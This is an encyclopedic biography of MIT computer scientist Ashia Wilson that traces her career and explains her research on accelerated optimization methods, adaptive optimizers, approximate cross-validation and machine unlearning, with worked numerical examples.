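# Ashia Wilson: education, career and research from Berkeley to MIT

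## Education, appointments, teaching and honours

Ashia C. Wilson is a statistician and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies optimization, the mathematics behind fitting machine-learning models to data. She also studies what happens when institutions use such models to make decisions about people. She has been an associate professor without tenure in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) since 1 July 2026, according to the department's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*.

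MIT appoints some associate professors without tenure (a permanent post), although at many universities the title comes with it. Under MIT's *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty*, a department that promotes someone to associate professor without tenure judges that the person's research and teaching are progressing well enough to hold promise of tenure later. The Academic Council reviews the case and the President decides. Tenure requires "first-rank status", a higher standard. Until then, each appointment lasts at most five years, and the total is normally at most eight.

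Wilson's promotion came on the usual schedule. MIT School of Science's *Information on the School of Science's standards and processes for faculty promotions* is a guide for a different part of the institute, but it describes its timing as normal across MIT. Under that schedule, the clock starts on 1 July of the year of appointment, and departments consider this promotion in the fifth academic year and tenure in the seventh. Wilson arrived in January 2021, so her fifth year is 2025–26. A tenure case would then fall in 2027–28, though leave and extensions can move it.

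She also holds the Lister Brothers Career Development Professorship, a chair for early-career faculty. MIT EECS's profile *Ashia Wilson*, which predates her promotion, gives the chair's full title, which commemorates Gordon K. Lister (MIT class of 1930) and Donald K. Lister (class of 1934).

### From Harvard to MIT

Wilson graduated from Harvard in 2011. A biography attached to a talk she gave in October 2020, Wilson (2020), *A Dynamical Perspective on Accelerated Methods*, credits her with undergraduate degrees in both applied mathematics and philosophy. MIT EECS's *Ashia Wilson named Junior Bose Award winner* (2026) instead gives a BA with a concentration (Harvard's word for a major) in applied mathematics and a minor in philosophy. The MIT version is better supported because it is more specific and Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering and applied sciences school, lists her only as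 "A.B. '11 (applied math)". The SEAS listing is limited evidence, though, since an engineering school has little reason to mention philosophy.

Wilson received her doctorate in statistics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Michael I. Jordan and Benjamin Recht as her advisors and *Lyapunov Arguments in Optimization* as her thesis.

Much of her later research assumes familiarity with how a computer trains a model. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it fits the data. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small. For example, a model might predict y as w times x, with w its only parameter, from two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). If the loss is the average squared error, then L(w) = 2.5(w − 2)². Gradient descent starts from a guess, computes the gradient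 (here just the slope of the loss at that guess) and moves w in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = old w − η × slope, where η is the step size. At w = 0 the slope is −10, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves to 1 and the loss drops from 10 to 2.5. The next step reaches 1.5, with a loss of about 0.63, and further steps approach 2, where the line passes through both points. With η = 0.5 the first step would overshoot to 5 and the loss would rise to 22.5. A large neural network has billions of parameters, so its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, but the update has the same form. At Berkeley, Wilson studied both how many steps the search needs and the separate question of whether the parameters it finds also predict well on new data.

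After Berkeley, Wilson was a postdoctoral researcher in the Machine Learning Group at Microsoft Research New England. The October 2020 biography for her talk gives her research interests as rigorous guarantees for how algorithms perform and frameworks for studying fairness and governance in machine learning. She had therefore stated her interest in the social side of the field before she took up the MIT post, although the talk was purely about optimization theory.

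MIT EECS also credits her with research at Google AI but gives no date. MIT LIDS mentions the Google work in *LIDS researchers win best paper award at ACM FAcct* (2024), in a biographical paragraph that also describes Wilson as joining the faculty "in January". She joined in January 2021, which does not fit an article from June 2024. The laboratory evidently reused a text from 2021, so the Google work probably dates from that year or earlier.

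In December 2020 she joined MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS) as a visiting scholar, and a month later she became an assistant professor in EECS.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | AB, applied mathematics | Harvard University |
| 2018 | PhD, statistics | University of California, Berkeley |
| Between the doctorate and MIT | Postdoctoral researcher | Microsoft Research New England |
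| December 2020 | Visiting scholar | LIDS, MIT |
| January 2021 | Assistant professor | EECS, MIT |
| 2023 | Principal investigator | Jameel Clinic, MIT |
| By summer 2024 | Lister Brothers Career Development Professor | EECS, MIT |
| July 2026 | Associate professor without tenure | EECS, MIT |

### Other ties within MIT

LIDS still lists Wilson among its researchers. Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, lists her as a 2023 principal investigator at the MIT Jameel Clinic, which works on machine learning in health. A copy of Wilson's homepage also lists an affiliation with the MIT Statistics and Data Science Center.

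Her connection with Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), a cross-departmental initiative of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, is a research grant. SERC announced its first seed grants in July 2024. The call drew nearly 70 proposals, on subjects from biased data to the carbon footprint of computing, Park (2024) reported in *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices*. SERC chose 16, each to receive up to $100,000. Wilson leads one of them, "Information Sharing, Competition, and Collusion via Algorithms", with Manish Raghavan, then an assistant professor of information technology at MIT. The title points to a worry in economics that firms which set prices by software may end up charging more than competition would allow, without agreeing to do so.

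On 1 May 2025 SERC held a symposium of 15 short talks on research supported by the grants. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Ethics of Computing Research Symposium 2025* lists Raghavan and Wilson as speakers on their project. Wilson appears in both the grant announcement and the symposium programme as a SERC-funded researcher, not as an officer of SERC.

### Teaching

Wilson designed an EECS course, 6.3950, "AI, Decision-making, and Society", with Raghavan and the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry. According to a description of *AI, Decision Making, and Society* under the neighbouring number 6.3952, students learn hypothesis testing and causal inference (working out whether one thing causes another) from statistics. They also learn two machine learning methods, supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) and reinforcement learning (training it through rewards).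 They then study how people apply these tools in criminal justice, healthcare, finance and social media.

The course emphasizes effects that are hard to see from the tool alone, such as feedback loops. For example, a lender has repayment records only for the people it has approved. If it trains its next model on those records, that model will have no data on how applicants rejected by the previous one would have repaid, so an early mistake can persist. The course aims to help students form their own principled views about such cases.

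Her other courses at MIT include the department's introduction to machine learning (6.390) and a class on data science and its uses for society (6.S964). MIT EECS's *EECS 2024 Awards* (2024) lists her as that year's recipient of the Louis D. Smullin Award, which is given for teaching excellence (MIT EECS, *2023 EECS Awards*). In 2026 she received the Junior Bose Award, which MIT gives each year to an outstanding contributor to education from among the faculty being proposed by their departments for promotion to associate professor without tenure. EECS promoted four people to that rank in 2026, including Wilson.

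### Research honours

Wilson's earliest honour on MIT's lists is a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, which pays for an individual's graduate study. Her other listed honours were all for joint work.

MIT EECS credits Wilson with the "NeurIPS '17 Spotlight Paper Award", and LIDS and Community Jameel repeat the phrase. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the main conferences in machine learning. The paper is Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, on a popular family of training methods, which Wilson wrote with Rebecca Roelofs, Mitchell Stern, Nati Srebro and Benjamin Recht. (MIT's pages drop the word "Gradient" from the title.)

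No such prize appears in the conference's own records. The organisers' opening slides, NeurIPS (2017), list three best papers, and this is not one of them. The official NeurIPS awards page has headings for best papers, a test-of-time award, a best demonstration and best reviewers, but none for spotlights. At NeurIPS a "spotlight" was a presentation slot, and the paper did not have one of those either. The NeurIPS programme lists it as an oral presentation on the afternoon of 6 December 2017. Orals were more selective than spotlights. The organisers accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions, 40 as orals, 112 as spotlights and 527 as posters. The oral slot was not an award, but it placed the paper among the 1.2% of submissions chosen for that format.

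Wilson was on the team that won a 2023 MIT Prize for Open Data for ORCHID (Organ Retrieval and Collection of Health Information for Donation), a dataset on how organs get from deceased donors to patients. MIT News' *Rewarding excellence in open data* reported that MIT's School of Science and the MIT Libraries gave the prize, which came with $2,500 in cash, to ten projects from more than 80 nominees. MIT Libraries' *2023 MIT Prize for Open Data* names 15 people behind ORCHID. Six were at MIT: Hammaad Adam, Vinith Suriyakumar, Tom Pollard, Benjamin Moody, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Wilson. Jennifer Erickson came from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, and Greg Segal from Organize, a group that works on organ donation. The other seven, Brad Adams, Diane Brockmeier, Kevin Lee, Ginny McBride, Kelly Ranum, Matthew Wadsworth and Janice Whaley, came from the agencies that supplied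 the data. The prize is mainly for early-career researchers, and Adam, then a graduate student, accepted it for the team.

Those agencies are the 56 organ procurement organizations in the United States, each with its own territory. When a patient on a ventilator meets agreed clinical criteria, the hospital refers the case to the local organization. Its staff assess whether donation is medically possible, approach the next of kin, document authorization, recover the organs and arrange their delivery. Researchers had little public data on these steps, although the organizations' results vary widely and more than 100,000 people are waiting for a transplant. Six organizations agreed in 2021 to share their records. The data paper, *Organ retrieval and collection of health information for donation* (Adam, Pollard and colleagues, 2026), reports 133,101 referrals across 13 states between 2015 and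 2021, of which 8,972, or about one in fifteen, led to a donation.

For each referral, ORCHID gives the patient's age, sex, race and cause of death, the time of every action by the organization's staff, and the outcome for each organ they recovered. Other tables hold blood tests, infection tests and vital signs. Donations per referral is a poor way to compare organizations, because hospitals do not refer every eligible death and the share they miss varies from place to place. In a last table, Adam and colleagues therefore use public statistics to estimate how many deaths in each territory had a cause and an age consistent with donation. The public figures omit the exact count in any county with fewer than ten deaths, so the team gives low, middle and high estimates by assuming one, four or nine deaths there. Even these counts overstate the number of possible donors, since the organizations'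 internal estimates suggest that only 30–40% of such deaths are viable candidates.

The dataset has other limits. The six organizations volunteered, so they may not resemble the other 50. Only two of them directly recorded whether staff had approached the family. For the other four, the team inferred this from a logged time of approach or a recorded answer. The team also left implausible values in place so that its cleaning would not bias later analyses.

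Adam, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) released the first version, *Organ Retrieval and Collection of Health Information for Donation (ORCHID)*, on 25 July 2023, three months before the prize ceremony. The second version added tables of tests and vital signs. By September 2025, Adam, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) had released version 2.1.1 under the same title. Only registered users who sign a data use agreement can download the files, so the dataset is "open" in a limited sense.

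In June 2024 Wilson shared a best paper award at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Rio de Janeiro for *Algorithmic Pluralism*, which is about people whom algorithmic decisions shut out of important opportunities. She wrote it with Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and computer scientist at Northeastern University, and two doctoral students she advises, Shomik Jain and Vinith Suriyakumar (Suriyakumar jointly with Ghassemi). MIT EECS calls it "the 2024 best paper award", but FAccT gave several that year. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* also marks a study of New York City's audits of algorithms for bias as a winner, and Microsoft congratulated a third team on its best paper award.

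## Doctoral research on optimization at Berkeley

Wilson's 2018 thesis concerns a family of training methods that mathematicians could prove to be fast but struggled to explain. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. On such a loss, gradient descent guarantees an error of order 1/k after k steps, where the error is the loss minus its lowest possible value. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a method that guarantees 1/k² for about the same work per step. Making the guaranteed error 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many steps with gradient descent but only ten times as many with Nesterov's method. No method that uses only gradient information about the loss can guarantee a better order on every smooth convex loss.

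Nesterov's method was the first accelerated method. It uses momentum, so each step partly repeats the one before. Boris Polyak had studied momentum in 1964, by analogy with a heavy ball rolling into a valley, but his proof covered only quadratic losses. Laurent Lessard and colleagues later found a convex function of one variable on which the standard heavy-ball method fails to converge. Nesterov's proofs covered smooth convex losses in general, but they came to rely on an algebraic device, the "estimate sequence", that other researchers found hard to interpret, and new accelerated methods tended to need new algebra. Momentum can also carry the parameters past the minimum and temporarily increase the loss, so a proof cannot simply show that the loss falls at every step.

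In her thesis, *Lyapunov Arguments in Optimization*, Wilson observes that essentially all convergence proofs share one structure. They present a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the algorithm runs, and derive an error bound from it. The thesis makes that argument explicit and uses it to simplify the theory and, "to a certain extent", unify it. Wilson first writes the algorithm as a continuous motion, then finds a Lyapunov function for that motion, and finally returns to discrete steps while keeping the same convergence rate.

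### The simplest case

For a loss f with gradient ∇f, the gradient descent update is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ), with η the step size as before. Dividing by η gives (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/η = −∇f(xₖ). As η shrinks towards zero, the left side becomes a velocity and the sequence of points becomes a smooth path X(t), called gradient flow:

dX/dt = −∇f(X)

Time t corresponds to η times the number of steps. For a convex f with minimizer x*, Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, gave this Lyapunov function:

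E(t) = t(f(X) − f(x*)) + ½|X − x*|²

Its rate of change is f(X) − f(x*) − t|∇f(X)|² − ⟨∇f(X), X − x*⟩, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. A convex function lies above its tangents, so f(X) − f(x*) is at most ⟨∇f(X), X − x*⟩. Those two terms therefore sum to zero or less, and the remaining term, −t|∇f(X)|², cannot be positive. So E never increases. It starts at ½|x₀ − x*|², where x₀ is the starting point, and it is always at least t times the error. Hence

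f(X(t)) − f(x*) ≤ |x₀ − x*|²/(2t)

This is now standard material, and *When Are Nesterov Trajectories Eventually Locally Minimizing?* (2026) recalls it among the field's basic facts.

For f(x) = ½x², starting from x₀ = 2, the bound at t = 4 is 4/8 = 0.5. The exact path is X(t) = 2e^(−t), so the true error is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. The bound is roughly 700 times too large here because it has to hold for every convex function whose minimizer lies at distance 2, including functions much harder to minimize than the parabola. On f(x) = |x|/4, with the corner at zero slightly rounded, the path moves at a constant speed of ¼. It has only reached x = 1 by t = 4, where the error is about 0.25, half the bound. A worst-case bound guarantees a maximum error but is often a poor estimate of the actual error. Knowing more about the loss helps. The parabola satisfies |∇f|² = 2f, which makes e^(2t)(f(X)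 − f(x*)) a Lyapunov function too, and this function gives the true error exactly.

Nesterov's method also has a continuous version. Su, Boyd and Candès showed that its path obeys X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0, the equation of a ball rolling with friction that fades over time, and that the error is at most 2|x₀ − x*|²/t². Each run of k steps also covers more time, √η·k instead of ηk. With η = 0.01 and a starting distance of 2, the error bound after a thousand steps is 0.2 for gradient flow and 0.0008 for the accelerated method.

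### The Bregman Lagrangian

*A variational perspective on accelerated methods in optimization* (Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan, 2016) starts from a general principle of motion and derives the algorithms from it, whereas Su, Boyd and Candès had started from Nesterov's algorithm and taken a limit. Andre Wibisono and Wilson contributed equally to the paper and had set out an early version in *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015).

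The principle comes from physics. A Lagrangian is, in the basic case, kinetic energy minus potential energy. A physical path makes the total of the Lagrangian over time, called the action, stationary: small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. The Euler–Lagrange equation turns that condition into an equation of motion. Wibisono and colleagues proposed the following function of position X, velocity V and time t, and called it the Bregman Lagrangian:

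L(X, V, t) = e^(α+γ) [ D_h(X + e^(−α)V, X) − e^β f(X) ]

The loss f plays the part of potential energy. The other term is kinetic energy, measured with a Bregman divergence: D_h(y, x) = h(y) − h(x) − ⟨∇h(x), y − x⟩, the gap at y between a convex function h and its tangent at x. With h(x) = ½|x|² it is half the ordinary squared distance, and other choices of h suit problems with a different geometry. The weights α, β and γ are functions of time, subject to two "ideal scaling" conditions:

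dβ/dt ≤ e^α and dγ/dt = e^α

The condition on γ removes an awkward term from the equation of motion. The condition on β is what the Lyapunov argument needs. The Lyapunov function is

E(t) = D_h(x*, X + e^(−α)X′) + e^β (f(X) − f(x*))

The derivative of E has two parts, and neither can be positive, one because f is convex and the other because dβ/dt ≤ e^α. E therefore never increases, and since the divergence is never negative, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−β).

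Setting β = p log t plus a constant, with matching α and γ, gives an error of order 1/tᵖ. The case p = 2 with ordinary distance recovers the equation of Su, Boyd and Candès. The case p = 3 is the continuous limit of another of Nesterov's methods, an accelerated form of Newton's method that uses second derivatives. Wibisono and colleagues also proved that all these paths are the same curve travelled at different speeds. Replacing t by t^(p/2) turns the p = 2 path into the path for any other p.

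That result holds for a continuous curve, which a computer has to follow in discrete steps. Keeping a faster rate in those steps requires a smoother loss and more computation per step. For general p, the paper's algorithm minimizes an approximation to f built from its first p − 1 derivatives. Even second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large neural network, which is one reason practitioners stay near p = 2.

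*Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method* (2021) showed that accelerated paths minimize the action only locally, so Nesterov's method can't be described as finding the path of least action overall. The convergence rates still hold because their proof uses only the equation of motion.

### Back to discrete steps

The obvious way to discretize the motion fails. When Wibisono and colleagues tried it on a quadratic function of two variables, the points approached the minimum, oscillated around it, and eventually diverged to infinity. A stable version needs an extra sequence of points, which Nesterov's constructions already contained. Wilson, Recht and Jordan developed the Lyapunov analysis of this problem in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization* (2016). The journal version, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2021),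 appeared after Wilson had moved to MIT.

For a smooth convex loss and ordinary distance, one version of the algorithm runs as follows, with Aₖ a growing sequence of weights and aₖ = Aₖ₊₁ − Aₖ:

1. Mix the two running points: xₖ₊₁ = (aₖ/Aₖ₊₁)zₖ + (Aₖ/Aₖ₊₁)yₖ.
2. Take a plain gradient step: yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ − η∇f(xₖ₊₁).
3. Take a longer, weighted step from the other point: zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − aₖ∇f(xₖ₊₁).

The discrete Lyapunov function copies the continuous one: Eₖ = ½|x* − zₖ|² + Aₖ(f(yₖ) − f(x*)). In one round it changes by at most

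½aₖ²|∇f(xₖ₊₁)|² + Aₖ₊₁(f(yₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ₊₁))

The first term is the error from taking discrete steps instead of following the continuous flow. The second is negative, because with a small enough η the gradient step lowers the loss by at least ½η|∇f(xₖ₊₁)|². This is why the method has the extra sequence y, whose progress cancels the discretization error. The cancellation works whenever aₖ² ≤ ηAₖ₊₁, and Aₖ = ηk²/4 satisfies that. The loss is then within 2|x₀ − x*|²/(ηk²) of its minimum, which is Nesterov's rate. The argument can't give a faster rate, because if A grew like k³, for example, a² would grow like k⁴ and eventually violate the inequality.

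Other choices of the y-step and the weights give other known methods, so one calculation replaces several separate proofs. Wilson and colleagues cover these cases, among others:

| Loss | Step that produces y | Guaranteed error after k steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex, possibly with kinks | None (y = x) | Order 1/√k |
| Convex, with a smooth gradient | Gradient step | Order 1/k² |
| Convex, with smooth derivatives up to order p − 1 | Step using all those derivatives | Order 1/kᵖ |
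| Strongly convex, with a smooth gradient | Gradient step | Order e^(−k/√κ) |

The last row of the table, which covers strongly convex losses, needed a new Lagrangian. These losses curve upward everywhere by at least some amount μ, as the parabola does, and the 2016 Lagrangian did not lead cleanly to the best discrete method for them. Wilson, Recht and Jordan changed the weighting of kinetic energy and obtained the motion X″ + 2√μ X′ + ∇f(X) = 0, whose friction stays constant. The table's κ is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least. With κ = 100, the guaranteed error falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ten steps, whereas plain gradient descent needs about a hundred steps for the same reduction.

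The older proofs used estimate sequences. An estimate sequence is a series of simple functions φₖ that the proof builds alongside the algorithm. The minimum of φₖ must stay at or above the current loss, while φₖ is pushed down towards f. Wilson and colleagues showed that rearranging the inequality Eₖ ≤ E₀ produces such a sequence, and that the standard sequences can be rearranged into a Lyapunov function. The equivalence covers Michel Baes's method for building estimate sequences, the only formal one they knew of. This gives the thesis's question a fairly strong answer for convex problems, because many of the separate proofs are the same proof written differently. Why acceleration happens is less settled. The argument shows exactly which terms cancel, but someone still has to guess the Lyapunov function.

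Later work has taken up some questions these papers left open. The 2021 paper suggested searching for Lyapunov functions by computer, and *A systematic approach to Lyapunov analyses of continuous-time models in convex optimization* (2022) reduced checking a whole class of them to a problem that a computer can solve numerically. Wibisono and colleagues had bounded the loss but had not shown that the points themselves converge, which does not follow from the bound when a loss has many minimizers. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025) proved that they do, using a Lyapunov function and help from AI. *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods* (2026) extended the Bregman Lagrangian to problems with linear constraints.

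The continuous view also loses information. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023), which Jordan co-wrote, acknowledges that Polyak's heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method can have the same continuous limit, although only Nesterov's achieves the 1/k² rate. Finer limits that still depend on the step size can distinguish the two methods.

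### Rescaled gradient descent

At Microsoft, Wilson continued this line with Wibisono and Lester Mackey, who also worked with her on cross-validation. The 2016 paper had included a "rescaled" gradient flow, in which the speed depends less on how steep the loss is. Wilson, Mackey and Wibisono (2019), in *Accelerating Rescaled Gradient Descent*, turned it into a practical algorithm:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η^(1/(p−1)) ∇f(xₖ) / |∇f(xₖ)|^((p−2)/(p−1))

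With p = 2 this is ordinary gradient descent. Larger values of p help on losses that are very flat near the minimum. For f(x) = x⁴/4 the gradient is x³, so gradient descent becomes very slow near zero, and after k steps the loss has fallen only to roughly the order of 1/k². With p = 4 the rescaled step is a fixed fraction of x. If that fraction is a tenth, each step shrinks x by 10% and the loss by about 34%.

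The team proved such rates for what they called strongly smooth functions and used a single Lyapunov function to accelerate the method in two ways. In small experiments, two of which used random 10-by-10 matrices, the rescaled methods clearly outperformed gradient descent, Nesterov's method and a recent method based on more accurate discretization. However, strong smoothness is a demanding assumption. For p above 2, it requires the second derivative to be zero at the minimum, which rules out any loss shaped like a parabola there.

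### Adaptive methods and errors on new data

All of this work concerns how fast an algorithm lowers the loss on its training data. In their 2017 paper, Wilson, Roelofs, Stern, Srebro and Recht examined whether the choice of algorithm also affects errors on new data. A model with more parameters than data points can usually fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, so two algorithms that both reach zero loss may produce very different models.

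The paper compared ordinary gradient methods with adaptive ones. Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its past gradients. A parameter that rarely receives a gradient therefore moves about as far as one that receives a large gradient every time. Adam had become the default in many software libraries by 2017.

Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem on which this equal treatment causes failure. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. The first feature equals the label, so a model could classify perfectly with that feature alone. The next two features always equal 1, so they carry no information. Each example also has features that appear in no other example, one if its label is +1 and five if it is −1.

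Suppose the training set has six positive and four negative examples, and the model adds up weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. The adaptive methods give every feature that occurs a weight of the same size, here ¼, either positive or negative. The training totals are exactly +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. A new example has none of the memorized one-off features, so only the first three features count. A new positive scores ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 0.75, and a new negative scores −¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 0.25. The model therefore classifies every new example as positive, and its error rate is the share of negatives, which can be arbitrarily close to half. Gradient descent also fits the training data exactly, but it finds the solution with the smallest total squared weight. That solution puts about 0.76 on the label feature and 0.09 on each constant one, so new positives score about 0.93,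 new negatives score about −0.58, and all are classified correctly.

The example proves that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but it can't show how often it does, because the team designed the data to be extreme. To investigate that, they trained neural networks on four tasks: classifying small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and two versions of parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of sentences. They compared the three adaptive methods with the heavy-ball method and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. They ran each experiment five times from random starting points.

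To compare the methods, the team tuned each one by trying a grid of five initial step sizes and extending it whenever the best value lay at an edge. They also tested two schedules for shrinking the step size, one that cut it at fixed intervals and one that cut it whenever performance on held-out data stopped improving. They picked the settings that did best on held-out data, except on CIFAR-10, where they had no held-out set and used the lowest training loss instead. They left all other settings at the software's defaults.

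On CIFAR-10, SGD misclassified 7.65% of test images, while RMSProp, the best adaptive method, misclassified 9.60%. The other gaps were smaller. SGD had the lowest test loss on *War and Peace*, with RMSProp close behind. In the first parsing task, SGD reached an accuracy score (F1) of 91.24 and Adam reached 91.11, but SGD needed 18 passes through the data to match the score Adam reached after 6. In the second parsing task, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data. Tuning Adam improved on its default settings in every case, despite its reputation for not needing tuning.

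Wilson and her coauthors urged practitioners to reconsider adaptive methods and said they were somewhat puzzled by Adam's popularity. Two replies weakened their case. In one, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed to weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at each step to prevent overfitting. In the usual implementation of Adam, dividing by past gradients also distorts this shrinkage. Their variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately, which made Adam competitive with SGD with momentum on image classification.

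In 2019, Dami Choi and colleagues objected to how the 2017 study had tuned Adam. Adam adds a small constant to the number it divides by, and the study had left that constant at its default. If the constant is very large, Adam divides every parameter's step by nearly the same number and behaves like ordinary momentum, so a thorough enough search should never leave Adam worse than momentum. In their experiments, which also tuned settings like this one, adaptive methods never did worse than SGD or momentum.

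The 2017 results still hold for the settings that the team tested, but they are a poor guide to training large models. None of the four networks was a transformer, the design behind modern language models. For transformers, practitioners have favoured AdamW, an adaptive method, even though it uses more memory than SGD. Liu called AdamW "largely the default" for pre-training in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, a talk from 2024 or earlier about a newer competitor.

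## Removing data from trained models

At Microsoft Research, Wilson began studying how a fitted model would change if some of its training data had been missing, a question that recurs in her later papers. Statisticians need the answer to judge how well a model will predict, and companies need it when someone asks them to delete a personal record. Refitting the model without the data gives the exact answer but often takes too much computation.

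### Approximate cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates a model's error on new data by refitting the model with part of the data left out. The leave-one-out version removes one data point, refits the model to the rest, measures the error on the removed point and repeats this for every point. People also use these error estimates to choose settings, such as λ, the strength of a penalty added to the loss to discourage large parameters. With 1,000 data points and 20 candidate values of λ, leave-one-out cross-validation takes 20,000 fits.

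Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, analysed a shortcut that replaces each refit with a single step. (Maximilian Kasy was then at Harvard.) Let β̂ be the parameters fitted to all n points. The gradient of the full objective, loss plus penalty, is zero there. Without point i, the gradient is therefore −∇ℓᵢ/n, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that point's own loss. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and moves in the opposite direction:

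β̃₋ᵢ = β̂ + H₋ᵢ⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ / n

H₋ᵢ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the objective without point i. The infinitesimal jackknife, a technique from the 1970s, replaces H₋ᵢ in this formula with the full-data Hessian H, so it needs only one matrix inversion instead of n.

For example, suppose the model is a single number β and the loss is the average of ½(z − β)² over the data 2, 4, 6 and 12. The best fit is the mean, 6, and refitting without 12 gives 4. The gradient for the removed point is 6 − 12 = −6, or −1.5 when divided by the original 4 points. Each point contributes ¼ to the curvature, so the curvature is 1 with all the data and ¾ without 12. The infinitesimal jackknife gives 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The Newton step on the remaining data gives 6 − 1.5/0.75 = 4, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. The jackknife's error shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 points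 and the same distance of 6 between the removed point and the mean, it would be about 0.000006.

If the loss and penalty are smooth and the objective curves upward enough, both shortcuts estimate the cross-validation error to within a constant divided by n². The same constant holds for every λ, which matters when people use the estimates to choose λ. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) had noted that existing theory covered only the assessment of a single fixed model. Choosing between models is harder because the error can have several low points as λ varies, so a small approximation error may lead to a very different λ. Wilson and colleagues proved that the fitted parameters are still close together, within order 1/n under some extra conditions. Sampling error is typically of order 1/√n or more, so with 10,000 points the shortcut adds an error of order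 0.0001 to an uncertainty of order 0.01.

These results fail for penalties with kinks, such as the lasso's. The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the parameters, which makes many of them exactly zero, where the absolute value has no second derivative. Earlier extensions updated only the nonzero parameters and ignored the kink. With a penalty of 5|β| in the example above, the full-data fit is 1, and the exact fit without the 12 is 0. The old extension of the jackknife gives −1.75, although every data point is positive. Wilson and colleagues instead used a proximal Newton step, which approximates the loss with a quadratic but keeps the penalty exact, and it gives 0 here. The proximal method restores the 1/n² accuracy for assessing a model. Its guarantee for choosing λ is only of order 1/√n, and the paper gives a lasso example in which the gap is that large.

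On three biological datasets, the proximal method was 14 to 27 times faster than full cross-validation, with relative errors below 2%. But the method depends on curvature. When the team halved the penalty on one dataset, it was 97 times faster, but the average error rose to 13.7%.

### Deleting a person's data

At MIT, Wilson and her doctoral student Vinith Suriyakumar applied this calculation to machine unlearning, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Cross-validation uses the leave-one-out model only to measure its error, while unlearning keeps the model for later use.

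The motivation was partly legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws let people ask companies to delete their data, and outsiders can sometimes recover personal data from a trained model. As Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, point out, the US Federal Trade Commission had already ordered a company to delete models and algorithms derived from its users' data as well as the data itself. Their method handles requests that arrive over time, one by one or in small batches:

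1. After training, compute the full-data Hessian once and invert it.
2. When person j asks for deletion, add H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ/n to the current parameters, with the gradient taken at the original fit.
3. If the penalty has kinks, apply the proximal step.
4. Add random noise and release the resulting model.

The noise hides the remaining difference from a retrained model. In the earlier example, deleting 12 moves the parameter from 6 to 4.5 before noise. Deleting the data point 6 as well leaves the parameter at 4.5, because that point's gradient at the original fit is zero. Retraining would give 3, the mean of 2 and 4, so the error grows from 0.5 to 1.5. The bound on the error after m deletions grows like m²/n², so the noise must grow too.

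Earlier Newton-based methods computed and inverted a new Hessian for each request. For a model with d parameters, that takes on the order of d³ operations, compared with d² for the new method. With 1,000 parameters, that is roughly a billion operations per request rather than a million.

The formal guarantee is called (ε, δ)-unlearning and resembles differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about people. For any set of possible models, the chance that the released model falls in that set is at most e^ε times the chance for a model retrained without the deleted data and with noise added, plus a small δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so apart from δ, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely for one model than for the other. Suriyakumar and Wilson acknowledge that it is unclear what a given ε means for someone's privacy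 in practice.

The paper also bounds how many people's data a company can delete before the model's error on new data rises too far. Ayush Sekhari, who later worked with both authors, had introduced this measure with colleagues in 2021. The guaranteed number falls with the fourth root of the number of parameters, whereas the guarantee for methods that ignore which records people want deleted falls with the square root. With 10,000 parameters, the first guarantee is reduced by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

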